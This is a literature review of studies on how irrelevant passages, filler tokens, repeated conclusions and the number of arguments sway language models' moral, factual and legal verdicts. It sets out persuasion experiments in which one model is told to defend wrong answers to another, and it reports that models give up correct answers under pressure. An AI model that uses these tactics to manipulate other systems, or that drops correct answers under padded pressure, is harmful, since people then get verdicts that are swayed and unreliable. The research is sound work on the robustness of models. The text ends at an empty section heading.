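The next table shows the percentage-point change from adding neutral passages to the cases in each collection. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the same case without a passage.

| Model | Rule-following action, clear-cut | Rule-following action, ambiguous | Norm Bank action is wrong | Reddit narrator is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
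| Gemma-3-4B | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −20.5* | −3.8* | +1.1 | −11.4* |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8* | +3.1* | +5.0* | −26.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +6.5* | −0.4 |

Shaw and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as an exception on Norm Bank because negative passages did not affect it as they did the other models. But their detailed figures show that it still reacted to irrelevant text. Neutral passages raised the probability of "wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%, while negative ones raised it only to 32.8%. On the Reddit posts, no kind of passage significantly changed GPT-4.1's verdicts.

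Neutral text had its largest effect in the study on Qwen's judgments of the Reddit posts. The probability that Qwen would clear the narrator and blame the other person rose from 46.6% to 72.8%. Positive and negative passages had similar effects, so the tone again explains little. Yet the same neutral passages made Qwen more likely to call an everyday action wrong, so irrelevant text does not always make a model harsher or always make it more lenient.

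The position of the passages may partly explain this. For Norm Bank and Reddit, the researchers put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. There the passage described the judge's day rather than the day of anyone in the case, so it differed from padding an argument.

The results marked with asterisks are also less general than they seem. The statistical tests accounted for differences between scenarios but not between passages, and there were only ten neutral passages. The results would therefore probably hold for new dilemmas of the same kind, but other neutral passages could have different effects. Peters and Rothbart found that one useless detail can weaken people's judgments while another strengthens them.

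### Warnings and reasoning

Igou and Bless removed dilution in people by warning them that some of the information might be irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues tried the same remedy on models by telling them to ignore morally irrelevant context, and found no consistent benefit. Qwen's drop after negative passages shrank from 11.9 points to 1.8, but Llama's drop after neutral passages grew slightly, from 20.5 points to 23.1.

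Letting a model reason before answering helped more. On a set of 50 clear-cut scenarios, negative passages lowered Qwen's score by 7.4 points without reasoning and 1.2 points with it. But its written reasoning still treated the passage as potentially relevant. After a text about an untidy roommate, the reasoning included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and how this could affect their decision, which is a prediction about behavior rather than a moral judgment. This resembles the response of participants in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment who found hidden meaning in Robert's cheerfulness, although thinking harder increased dilution in those participants and reduced it in Qwen.

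### Small edits to real quarrels

A larger study made much smaller additions to the same kind of Reddit post. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or whether more information was needed. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

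| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove a minor sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Narrator says that friends support them | 9.1% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Narrator says the other person has done this before | 10.6% |
| Narrator denies doing wrong | 11.0% |
| Narrator says that friends blame them | 11.6% |
| Narrator admits having done this before | 12.1% |

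The added sentence, such as a remark that the weather was warm for the season, is strictly irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard verdict changes after such edits as mostly noise. When they gave a model the same unedited post three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases on average, about as often as verdicts changed after a trivial edit.

That comparison overstates the noise. If a model gives a stray verdict one time in 50, three runs will fail to agree about 6% of the time, but one further run will differ from the majority only about 2% of the time. The 2% figure is the relevant one because each edited post is run only once. If a model's verdicts vary between two options, the true noise rate is between a third and two thirds of the published one. For GPT-4.1, the true rate is then at most 2.6%, while trivial edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts. For DeepSeek, the least consistent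 of the four models, the rate is up to 8.9%, so noise could explain all of the 8.2% that changed.

Some of the remaining effect may come from careless editing. Two people checked 100 edited posts of all kinds. One found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, although both thought every post kept its central conflict.

Verdicts changed about equally often in both directions after trivial edits. An irrelevant sentence therefore made some verdicts less stable without making the models more or less favourable to the narrator overall, which supports neither dilution nor length bias. However, the added sentence was very short relative to the posts. It had at most 20 tokens and the posts had at least 1,000 characters, whereas Shaw and colleagues put 941 characters of story before Norm Bank questions that averaged 57 characters.

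Other changes that added no moral information altered far more verdicts than mentioning the weather did. Retelling a quarrel in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. An experiment on padding would therefore have to keep the point of view and the placement of the instructions fixed, or these effects could hide the effect of padding.

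### When a narrator's defence backfires

The six appeals are harder to classify as padding. A narrator who admits to having behaved this way before is giving new evidence, and one who reports that friends think they overreacted is also doing so, to a lesser degree. The report of friends' disapproval, which the researchers call social proof, had the largest effect of the appeals meant to increase blame, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. A model that becomes more critical after reading it may simply be taking the friends' opinion into account.

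"I don't think I did anything wrong here" comes closer to a weak point, because the narrator's account is already a case for their innocence and this sentence adds almost nothing to it. Adding it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had expected it to help the narrator.

In one example, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he tried to talk her out of it. The original post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the edit replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

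Dilution could produce this result. Under the averaging rule, a near-worthless remark pulls a judgment toward the middle, making a model harsher on narrators it would have cleared and more lenient on those it would have blamed. Before any edits, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other person, so a pull toward the middle could increase blame on narrators overall. But adding a remark about the weather should have a similar effect, and it didn't shift blame in either direction. Averaging could explain both results only if models give the narrator's self-defence much more weight than the weather, which is possible because the self-defence at least concerns the question.

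Van Nuenen and Sachdeva prefer to explain the effect as an inference about the speaker, like the suspicion that can make a weak point count against an advocate. In their account, models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason to doubt the narrator. A Bayesian listener would do the same if people in the wrong insist on their innocence more often than people in the right. This seems plausible on a forum where people ask whether they were at fault, because someone who insists they weren't may not be open to another answer.

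*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether real people had changed theirs, and found that models relied more on signs of credibility and closeness to the topic, and less on novelty and emotional engagement. So models seem to respond to how credible a speaker sounds, although this evidence concerns persuasion in general, not narrators who defend themselves.

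In the caffeine case, at least, the models did not mention credibility when explaining their verdicts. Claude called the man paternalistic, and DeepSeek wrote that he had failed to respect his girlfriend's autonomy. Both criticisms apply equally to the original post. This is only weak evidence against the inference account, because models' explanations are an unreliable guide to what changed their verdicts.

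Another possible explanation is that the edits removed remorse. Gemini was instructed to remove or replace anything that conflicted with the narrator's self-defence, such as an admission that they had probably overreacted. In one example, it deleted the narrator's remark that they felt bad for blowing up. A narrator who shows no remorse may deserve a harsher verdict, even if the added sentence had no effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could separate the explanations by adding the self-defence without deleting anything and sorting the results by the original verdict. Narrators who were originally blamed should benefit under averaging but not under suspicion. For now, an inference about the speaker is more likely than dilution, but the deleted remorse could account for the whole 1.9 points.

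### Training a model to argue about morals

If models can learn to write good moral arguments, they might also learn to tell a strong reason from a weak one. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested the related idea that rewarding good moral arguments would improve a model's moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each forced a choice between two duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and those it preferred earned a higher reward in training.

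Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. The share of indirect answers to 1,391 posts asking for advice also fell, from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model did not become better at resisting a user's account of a situation. On the same advice posts, the share of answers that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When a larger model scored the same answers separately, the increase was 4.3 points. A second measure checked whether the model sided with whoever was telling the story, even when the two people in a conflict each told it from their own side. That rate hardly changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. On a test that asks for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

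None of these tests measures whether adding an argument changes the model's judgment. Accepting a user's framing means taking their premises for granted, which is different from giving their reasons too much weight. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. If so, padding that looks like a premise could influence such a model more than an obvious digression would, but they did not test this.

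They also tested how well the model judged other people's arguments before and after its training in moral argument, using pairs that human raters had already scored. On pairs where the model gave a clear answer both times, its agreement with the humans barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But it became less consistent. The share of pairs on which it called a tie, or changed its preference when the order changed, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

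The training data may also show a length bias. When the model compared its own moral arguments, it tended to prefer the longer ones, and the researchers had to subtract a length penalty to cancel this. The preference doesn't prove a bias, because longer arguments can also be better. These results all come from one small model, with a single training run for each version, and a stronger model might learn something different.

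### Experiments that come closest

Huang and Zhang probably came closest to running a graded test, in a part of their study that involved no user pressure. They chose moral vignettes on which a model usually gave one verdict but occasionally gave the other. They then placed the rarer verdict in the transcript as the model's own earlier answer and asked the question again. The verdict appeared alone, with a rationale of the model's usual length, or with a rationale twice as long.

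A model that ignored the transcript would have returned to its usual verdict 79% of the time. When the transcript gave a verdict without a rationale, the nine models returned to their usual verdict about 42% of the time. This fell to 31% with a normal rationale and 29% with one twice as long. Adding a rationale therefore kept the models from returning to their usual verdict in about 10 more cases out of 100, and doubling its length did so in fewer than two more.

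This result is evidence against strong dilution, since the longer rationale did at least as well as the shorter one. It is weaker evidence of length bias, because the longer text may have contained extra reasons. The gain is also much smaller than the one *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports for meaningless filler in messages between models. Most importantly, the models were reading what looked like their own words, and a model may defer to its own earlier answer when it would not defer to an advocate.

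Conversations between two models are a more natural but less controlled way to vary the amount of argument. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, had one model try to talk another out of its choice in 100 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. Conversations lasted from two to ten turns, and longer ones changed slightly more decisions, with little gain after four turns. The exception was the smallest model, which tended to drift out of its role as the conversation went on. An extra turn can bring a new reason, a repeated one or just more insistence, so it is unclear which of these caused the small rise.

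The ambiguity of the case affected persuasion far more than the length of the conversation did. When Llama-3.1-70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, it shifted Haiku's probability of choosing an action by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 in clear-cut ones.

*MillStone* (2025) varies how many human-written arguments models see on each side of a contentious issue: none, arguments on one side only, three against one, or equal numbers on both sides. Comparing these conditions can show whether models respond to the balance of arguments. But the design does not grade the arguments by strength, so when three arguments sway a model, all three may have been good, rather than one good and two poor.

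*When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study outside ethics, compared the effect of a relevant fact with that of a control, irrelevant text of the same length. The relevant fact made five models more likely to treat the information they had as enough to decide a medical case, while the irrelevant text made them less likely to, at least when they answered without reasoning.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds irrelevant details to moral cases in two strengths. The milder version adds facts with no moral bearing. The stronger one also adds facts that could matter in other circumstances but do not matter here, much like the pseudorelevant facts that diluted people's judgments in Hilton and Fein's experiments. Two experts who checked 30 of the cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. The study asked models to identify the morally relevant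 features of a case, not to say whether they accepted a conclusion. If models were asked about a conclusion instead, the same materials could test the effect of irrelevant points in a moral argument, but testing weak points would require new materials.

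## Meaningless filler and repeated conclusions in persuasion between models

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, first posted in September 2025, Zhao and colleagues found what looks like length bias. Meaningless filler made a small model much more likely to give up a correct answer. The questions were factual rather than moral, but unlike the moral studies, the experiment separates a message's length from its content.

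### One model argues with another

In each trial, one model (the persuader) argued for an answer to a question that another model (the listener) had already answered. The factual questions were almost 10,000 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tried to persuade the listener only if its first answer was right. They told the persuader to treat a wrong answer as completely true and explain why it made sense. The listener then saw the question again, with the persuader's message presented as another participant's contribution, and had to reply with a single letter.

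They also used 1,000 contested claims, which the listener could support, oppose or stay neutral on. The persuader's goal was to make the listener neutral if it had taken a side, or to move it to a randomly chosen side if it had been neutral.

Besides the persuasion rate, Zhao and colleagues report a remain rate, the share of trials in which the listener keeps its own answer. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because the listener can also switch to an answer that neither model had given.

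On the contested claims, a high persuasion rate may partly reflect doubt, because a listener that has only become less sure of its view will probably choose "neutral", which counts as persuasion. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked some listeners to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 and calculated how much of the distance to the persuader's position each had covered. For example, a listener that moves from 2 to 4 when the target is 5 has covered two thirds of it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, covered at least 90% of the distance on average with each of four persuaders. Padding could hardly have increased its agreement further, so claims like these are poorly suited to testing this model for length bias.

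### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. When persuaders included this thinking in their messages, the persuasion rate rose by 21 percentage points on average. The added text may have persuaded listeners because it contained more reasons or because it made the message longer.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's thinking text with other material and kept the rest of the message. The persuader was Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, and the listener was Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from MMLU.

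| In place of the thinking text | Persuasion rate | Change from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | |
| The original thinking text | 65.8% | +19.5 |
| Filler tokens of the same length | 62.3% | +16.0 |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% | +15.3 |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% | +24.6 |
| Another model's thinking text on the same question | 32.4% | −13.9 |

The filler tokens are blanks that software normally uses to make several texts equally long. They have no content, so the rise from 46.3% to 62.3% measures the effect of added length alone. That is 82% of the rise produced by the real thinking text, which added only 3.5 points more than the same amount of filler. Random tokens from the model's ordinary vocabulary had nearly the same effect as the filler, so the result does not depend on one peculiar token. Repeating the conclusion worked better than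 either the filler or the thinking text.

However, the filler replaced the reasoning text with blanks, which gave the listener nothing to judge. Weak reasons differ because a listener can recognise them as weak and count them against the persuader. The repeated conclusion is not quite a redundant point either, because it restates the claim rather than a reason for believing it.

The last row shows that content still matters, because adding thinking text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the message less persuasive than adding nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poor or conflicting reasoning. Gemini, a stronger model, may have noted in its thinking that the answer it had to defend was wrong. Qwen would then have been reading a counter-argument, and the drop would not be an example of dilution. The researchers also didn't match this text to the length of the original, although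 they did so for the other replacements.

### Varying the length and the repetitions

The next table shows the persuasion rate when Zhao and colleagues added fixed amounts of each material. For comparison, the original thinking text averaged 362 tokens.

| Added material | 20 tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 47.0% | 49.9% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
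| Random tokens | 54.7% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Persuasion rises steadily with length in all three rows, which is good evidence that length has an effect of its own. But 20 filler tokens raised persuasion by less than one point over the message without them, while 20 random tokens raised it by more than eight, so something about the random tokens besides their number must have affected Qwen. Adding 20 tokens of the conclusion, roughly one sentence, raised persuasion by 16 points, slightly more than the next 980 tokens did.

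Zhao and colleagues then held the total length at 362 tokens and varied the number of copies of the conclusion, using filler for the rest. The persuasion rate was 62.3% with filler alone, about 73% with one copy, and between 72.4% and 74.9% with two to ten copies. The lack of a steady rise after the first copy suggests that Qwen didn't treat every repetition as new evidence.

The benefit of a repeated conclusion may have little to do with evidence. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had models play social media users who scrolled through five news feeds that all contained one statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Qwen2.5-7B rated the repeated statement as truer, more important and more interesting, which suggests that it rates familiar text higher in general. Two other small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B,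 also rated repeated statements as truer.

GPT-5-nano, the newest model that Bouleimen and colleagues tested, did not rate repeated statements as truer and was mildly sceptical of them. Zhao and colleagues' figures may therefore not apply to current models. The replacement experiment used only the pair Hunyuan-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and much stronger models have since superseded both.

### Did the filler persuade Qwen or confuse it?

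Filler might raise the persuasion rate without making the argument seem any better. If it disrupted Qwen's processing, Qwen could stop producing the right answer and instead repeat the only one it had been given.

Software normally hides padding tokens from language models. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, studied what happens when the software fails to hide them from models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Even small amounts of padding changed the models' internal representations, and the smaller models wrote worse text.

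Long inputs can also reduce accuracy by themselves. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant tokens until MMLU problems were 30,000 tokens long cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 24.2%, although the model could still reproduce almost every problem exactly. But Zhao and colleagues never added more than 1,000 tokens, and ordinary text seems to do little harm at such lengths. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the MMLU accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the listener, only from 59.1% to 57.5%. The same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%, but half as much had no such effect.

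In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), researchers tried to talk models that read both images and text out of correct answers, then replaced the persuasive paragraphs with neutral ones of the same length. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with the neutral paragraphs, while a single persuasive paragraph lowered it much more. Neutral text therefore did almost nothing by itself, though it might still strengthen an argument that it accompanies. Zhao and colleagues' study lacks this control, because its filler always accompanies a persuasive message. Giving Qwen only the filler would show how many correct answers it loses through confusion alone.

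The fixed order of the options is another weakness. Zhao and colleagues always made the correct answer option A and the persuader's answer option D. If filler made Qwen more likely to choose the last option, this would have looked like persuasion. Varying the order, as Shaw and colleagues did, would have prevented this confusion.

### Does attention to the conclusion explain the result?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that listening models pay attention to confident conclusions and neglect the reasoning. Attention here means the weight a model gives each earlier token when processing a new one, which determines how much information it takes from that earlier token. In one example, a short, confident assertion received an average attention score of 11.1%, while the longer passage of reasoning received 0.39%.

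This is weak evidence. It comes from a single example, and if the scores are averages per token, they favour short passages. Attention weights must add up to 100%, so a long passage can receive more attention in total and still have a low average. Zhao and colleagues caution that attention weights are not causal evidence, since a model may attend to a token without its answer depending on it.

They therefore also ran a masking test that stopped the conclusion's tokens from exchanging information with the rest of the text. Masking had the strongest effect in the first five of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, the successive stages in which the model processes text. Intervening like this is better than reading off weights, but hiding the conclusion also hides which answer the persuader wants. Any listener, however rational, would then be harder to persuade of that answer.

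Masking can itself disrupt a model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* reports that models searching a 32,000-token text for information were at least 96% accurate when neutral filler was visible and at most 54% accurate when the same filler was masked. The masked tokens leave a kind of long gap that does not occur in training. A masked sentence leaves a much shorter gap, so this is probably a minor problem for Zhao and colleagues' test.

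In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide the missing causal evidence. They gave models factual questions, once with a persuasive passage and once with a neutral sentence in its place. Then they copied the activity of single components from the neutral run into the persuasive one to see which restored the correct answer. Only a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, made much difference. In Llama-3, in cases where persuasion had originally succeeded, copying one head's attention pattern alone raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 42 percentage points.

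These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Earlier heads direct their attention in response to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as "Nigeria" when the passage argues for that wrong answer. Successful persuasion looked like a sudden jump from one option to another rather than a gradual loss of confidence. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in four model families, though only on multiple-choice tasks.

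The mechanism fits the effect of repetition well. One more mention of the wrong answer could be enough to redirect these heads, so the next nine would add little. But attention to the conclusion can explain at most part of the result, because blank filler contains no keywords and still raised persuasion by 16 points.

### Thinking and warnings as protection

Thinking makes persuaders more convincing and listeners harder to persuade. On MMLU, it made listeners up to 10 points less susceptible to wrong answers. On contested claims, the benefit depended heavily on the persuader. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B moved 53% of the way to Qwen's position with thinking and 87% without. With the other three persuaders, thinking reduced the shift by at most four points.

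Zhao and colleagues measured resistance on MMLU only when the listener's first answer was correct. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) points out that a model that resists persuasion in these cases may also hold on to its mistakes.

Other studies suggest that thinking does not generally protect models against useless text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy about as much in models that reason by default as in models with no reasoning mode. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources influenced four newer models. Sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off.

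Thinking seems to help most when a model can check the answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how well 23 models resisted a group's wrong answers and how readily they accepted its right ones. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, reasoning before answering improved resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither by much. Moral questions may fall between the two. A model can compare a clear-cut dilemma with common moral rules, and Shaw and colleagues found that thinking protected Qwen3-4B in such cases. Close calls have no obvious check.

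Zhao and colleagues also tested a warning that told the listener to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the persuader's message, explain why these should not affect its reasoning, and rely on its own knowledge. This lowered the persuasion rate and raised the remain rate in every model they tested it on. But the listener could also write out an evaluation before answering, whereas the ordinary prompt allowed only a single letter, so some of the benefit may have come from the chance to reason.

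The warning also suppresses legitimate updating. It tells the listener to decide from its own knowledge and not from the other participant's persuasion, which is bad advice if the participant is right. A model that followed it strictly would ignore good moral arguments as well as padded ones.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured a similar trade-off. Their test framework, DuET-PD, gave models misleading arguments after correct answers and valid corrections after wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its correct answers and accepted 99% of corrections. After training that rewarded only resistance, it gave up 7% of its correct answers but accepted just 14% of corrections. Training that also rewarded accepting good corrections kept acceptance at 89%, but the model still gave up 74% of its correct answers. A prompt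 asking for caution hardly changed either figure.

### Bare assertion against elaborated appeals

DuET-PD can also be used to compare a bare assertion with the same assertion followed by an argument. Every message stated which answer was supposedly correct. In one condition the message ended there, and in six others it went on to make an appeal. The persuader sent three messages in a row. The table shows how often models had abandoned a correct answer after the third message, averaged over MMLU-Pro and a set of safety questions. The larger models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the smaller ones are seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

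| Message | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion alone | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| With evidence | 40.9% | 74.0% |
| With a logical argument | 40.3% | 73.4% |
| With an authority's endorsement | 40.2% | 76.0% |
| With an expert's endorsement | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| With an appeal to positive emotion | 34.1% | 65.8% |
| With an appeal to negative emotion | 34.7% | 65.9% |

Evidence and argument made the larger models about eight points more likely to give in. The smaller models gave in about as often to a bare assertion as to an assertion with reasons. Tan and colleagues suggest that the larger models engage with the substance of an argument, while the smaller ones have limited capacity to process it.

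These results do not fit a simple length bias, because the longer messages did not persuade the smaller models more. They may have had little room to do so, at least on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-7B gave up 90% of its correct answers on average across all the messages. But limited room cannot explain why adding an emotional appeal to the assertion reduced persuasion by 10 points. This drop resembles dilution, since hope or fear has little bearing on which answer to an exam question is correct.

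The same appeals also made the smaller models three to five points less likely to accept a valid correction, so the drop was not limited to misleading messages. But an emotional appeal on a factual question may look manipulative, and a model could reasonably treat the speaker as less reliable because of it. Testing a neutral irrelevant passage of the same length would help show whether the drop came from diluting the argument or from making the speaker seem less trustworthy.

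### Many shallow arguments

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing weak reasons in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They had models argue for false facts, such as that a person worked in Paris rather than Munich, using one of 11 strategies. For "argument quantity", models were told to provide "numerous shallow but detailed arguments". For "argument quality", they were told to use sound, well-structured arguments supported by evidence, and for "authority", to write as a respected expert and cite credible-sounding sources. The researchers requested a long paragraph for every strategy, so the messages probably did not differ greatly in length.

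Each model acted as both persuader and listener on 1,919 test cases. The table shows the share of cases in which the listener accepted the false fact. The overall figures for GPT-4o are calculated from its results on four types of fact.

| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 19% |
| Argument quality | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 17% |
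| Argument quantity | 24.1% | 47.5% | 70.4% | 17% |
| Authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 20% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% | 23% |

Qwen and Falcon were about six points more likely to accept the false fact after many shallow arguments than after a few good ones. Llama was seven points less likely to accept it, and GPT-4o hardly differed. Repetition was more effective than either strategy on every model except Llama. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding for Qwen. Llama received only messages written by Llama, so its lower acceptance after many shallow arguments may mean that it resists such arguments or that it writes them badly.

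In one example, a long list of shallow arguments worked better on GPT-4o than an appeal to authority. The false claim was that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai. GPT-4o's arguments included that Thai script could inspire new designs and that the language could attract members from Southeast Asia. These would be reasons for the society to adopt Thai, but they are weak or irrelevant as evidence that it has done so.

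Ju and colleagues compared a case made of many poor reasons with a case made of better ones. The persuader wrote a new message for each strategy, so the quantity messages did not contain the arguments from the quality messages. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when weak points are added to a strong one. To test padding, both messages would have to include the better reasons.

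## The number of arguments when models judge legal disputes

Experienced lawyers have long advised against using every argument available. In *Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, Jackson (1951), then a justice of that court, told lawyers that claiming many errors in an appeal would "dilute and weaken a good case". He thought a long list suggests that the lawyer lacks confidence in any item on it. Barnett and colleagues later tested this kind of inference about an advocate in an experiment with sticks. Jackson also understood that lawyers hesitate to drop even their weakest point because some judge might like it.

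The legal scholar Oisin Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis looked for such an effect in language models acting as judges. Suttle (2026) explains in *Judge Dread?* that they mainly wanted to know how far an advocate's skill can sway a model's verdict, but they also counted the arguments on each side. They let each advocate choose how many arguments to make, whereas Ju and colleagues had told models to write many shallow ones.

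### Two advocates and a judge

The disputes were 15 real appeals from the Irish Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the US federal appeals courts. The human judges had disagreed on all of them. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each submission, they had to write the strongest honest argument for one party in no more than 300 words. Each model wrote five submissions for each side of each case from the facts and the central legal question alone, and five more after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 1,200 submissions.

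Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model at different reasoning levels. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission for each party, each written by a different advocate. It had to reason step by step and name the party that a court in that country should favour. Each judge completed 1,200 trials, for a total of 24,000.

Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so one that won more than half its trials must have done so because of its submissions rather than an easier side. By this measure, every judge was open to persuasion. The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

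### Which side made more arguments?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the arguments in every submission, treating each self-standing point in the party's favour as one argument. Suttle and Lillis left out trials in which both sides had the same number. Their p-values imply that about 770 trials per judge remained. If the number of arguments had no effect on a judge's decisions, the side with more arguments would usually win between 46.5% and 53.5% of those trials.

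The table shows how often the side with more arguments won. The last column gives the coefficient from a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of winning change with each additional argument. A positive coefficient means that sides with more arguments tended to win more often. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Judge | Side with more arguments won | Regression coefficient |
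|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, small thinking budget | 42.6%* | −0.234* |
| Gemini 3 Pro, large thinking budget | 44.7%* | −0.146* |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 45.5%* | −0.030 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 48.4% | −0.060 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 50.9% | +0.098 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 52.0% | +0.161* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large thinking budget | 52.0% | +0.152* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, small thinking budget | 52.2% | +0.155* |
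| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 53.1% | +0.098 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54.2%* | +0.134* |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 54.7%* | +0.332* |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 56.6%* | +0.322* |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 56.9%* | +0.329* |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 58.8%* | +0.326* |

The other six judges were two versions of DeepSeek, two of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the small models Mistral and Magistral. Their win rates were between 49.1% and 53.5%, and none differed significantly from 50%.

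Based on the Qwen coefficients, one more argument is associated with a rise in a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. For Gemini 3 Pro with the small thinking budget, it is associated with a fall from 50% to 44%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the number of arguments has a small but significant effect on most of their judges.

The win rate and the regression give different results for several judges. GPT-5.1 on low reasoning sided significantly against the longer list, but its regression coefficient is close to zero. Three of the four Claude judges have significant positive coefficients but unremarkable win rates, as does one version each of DeepSeek and Flash-Lite. The results can differ because the win rate ignores how many more arguments one side made, while the regression uses the number of arguments. GPT-5.1 may have ruled against a side with one extra argument more often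 than a side with three. That would be odd if extra arguments diluted a case, because three should then do at least as much harm as one.

### Do strong judges dilute while weak ones count?

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the strongest models available when Suttle and Lillis chose their judges, while the Qwen models and GPT-5-nano were much less capable. This might suggest that strong models react to a long list as Jackson did, while weak models just count the arguments.

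*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a later experiment on newer models, examined when models give in to a user who pushes back and found a loosely similar split. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro conceded less often when the user's statement was stronger, while the much smaller Ministral 14B conceded more often. But the stronger statements may just have been pushier, and the experiment did not vary the number of arguments.

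Suttle and Lillis's own results do not fit this reading well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also a leading model, but it leaned slightly towards the side with more arguments. Neither of the small models, Mistral and Magistral, showed a reliable preference. More reasoning did not strengthen the supposed dilution either. It moved both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 closer to 50%, although these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

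The eight significant win rates in the table are also not fully independent, because they come from five models and all the judges read the same pairs of submissions. If the side with the longer list of arguments happened to have the weaker case in some of those pairs, every judge that ruled against the weaker case would appear to be penalizing long lists.

### What else differs when a side makes more arguments

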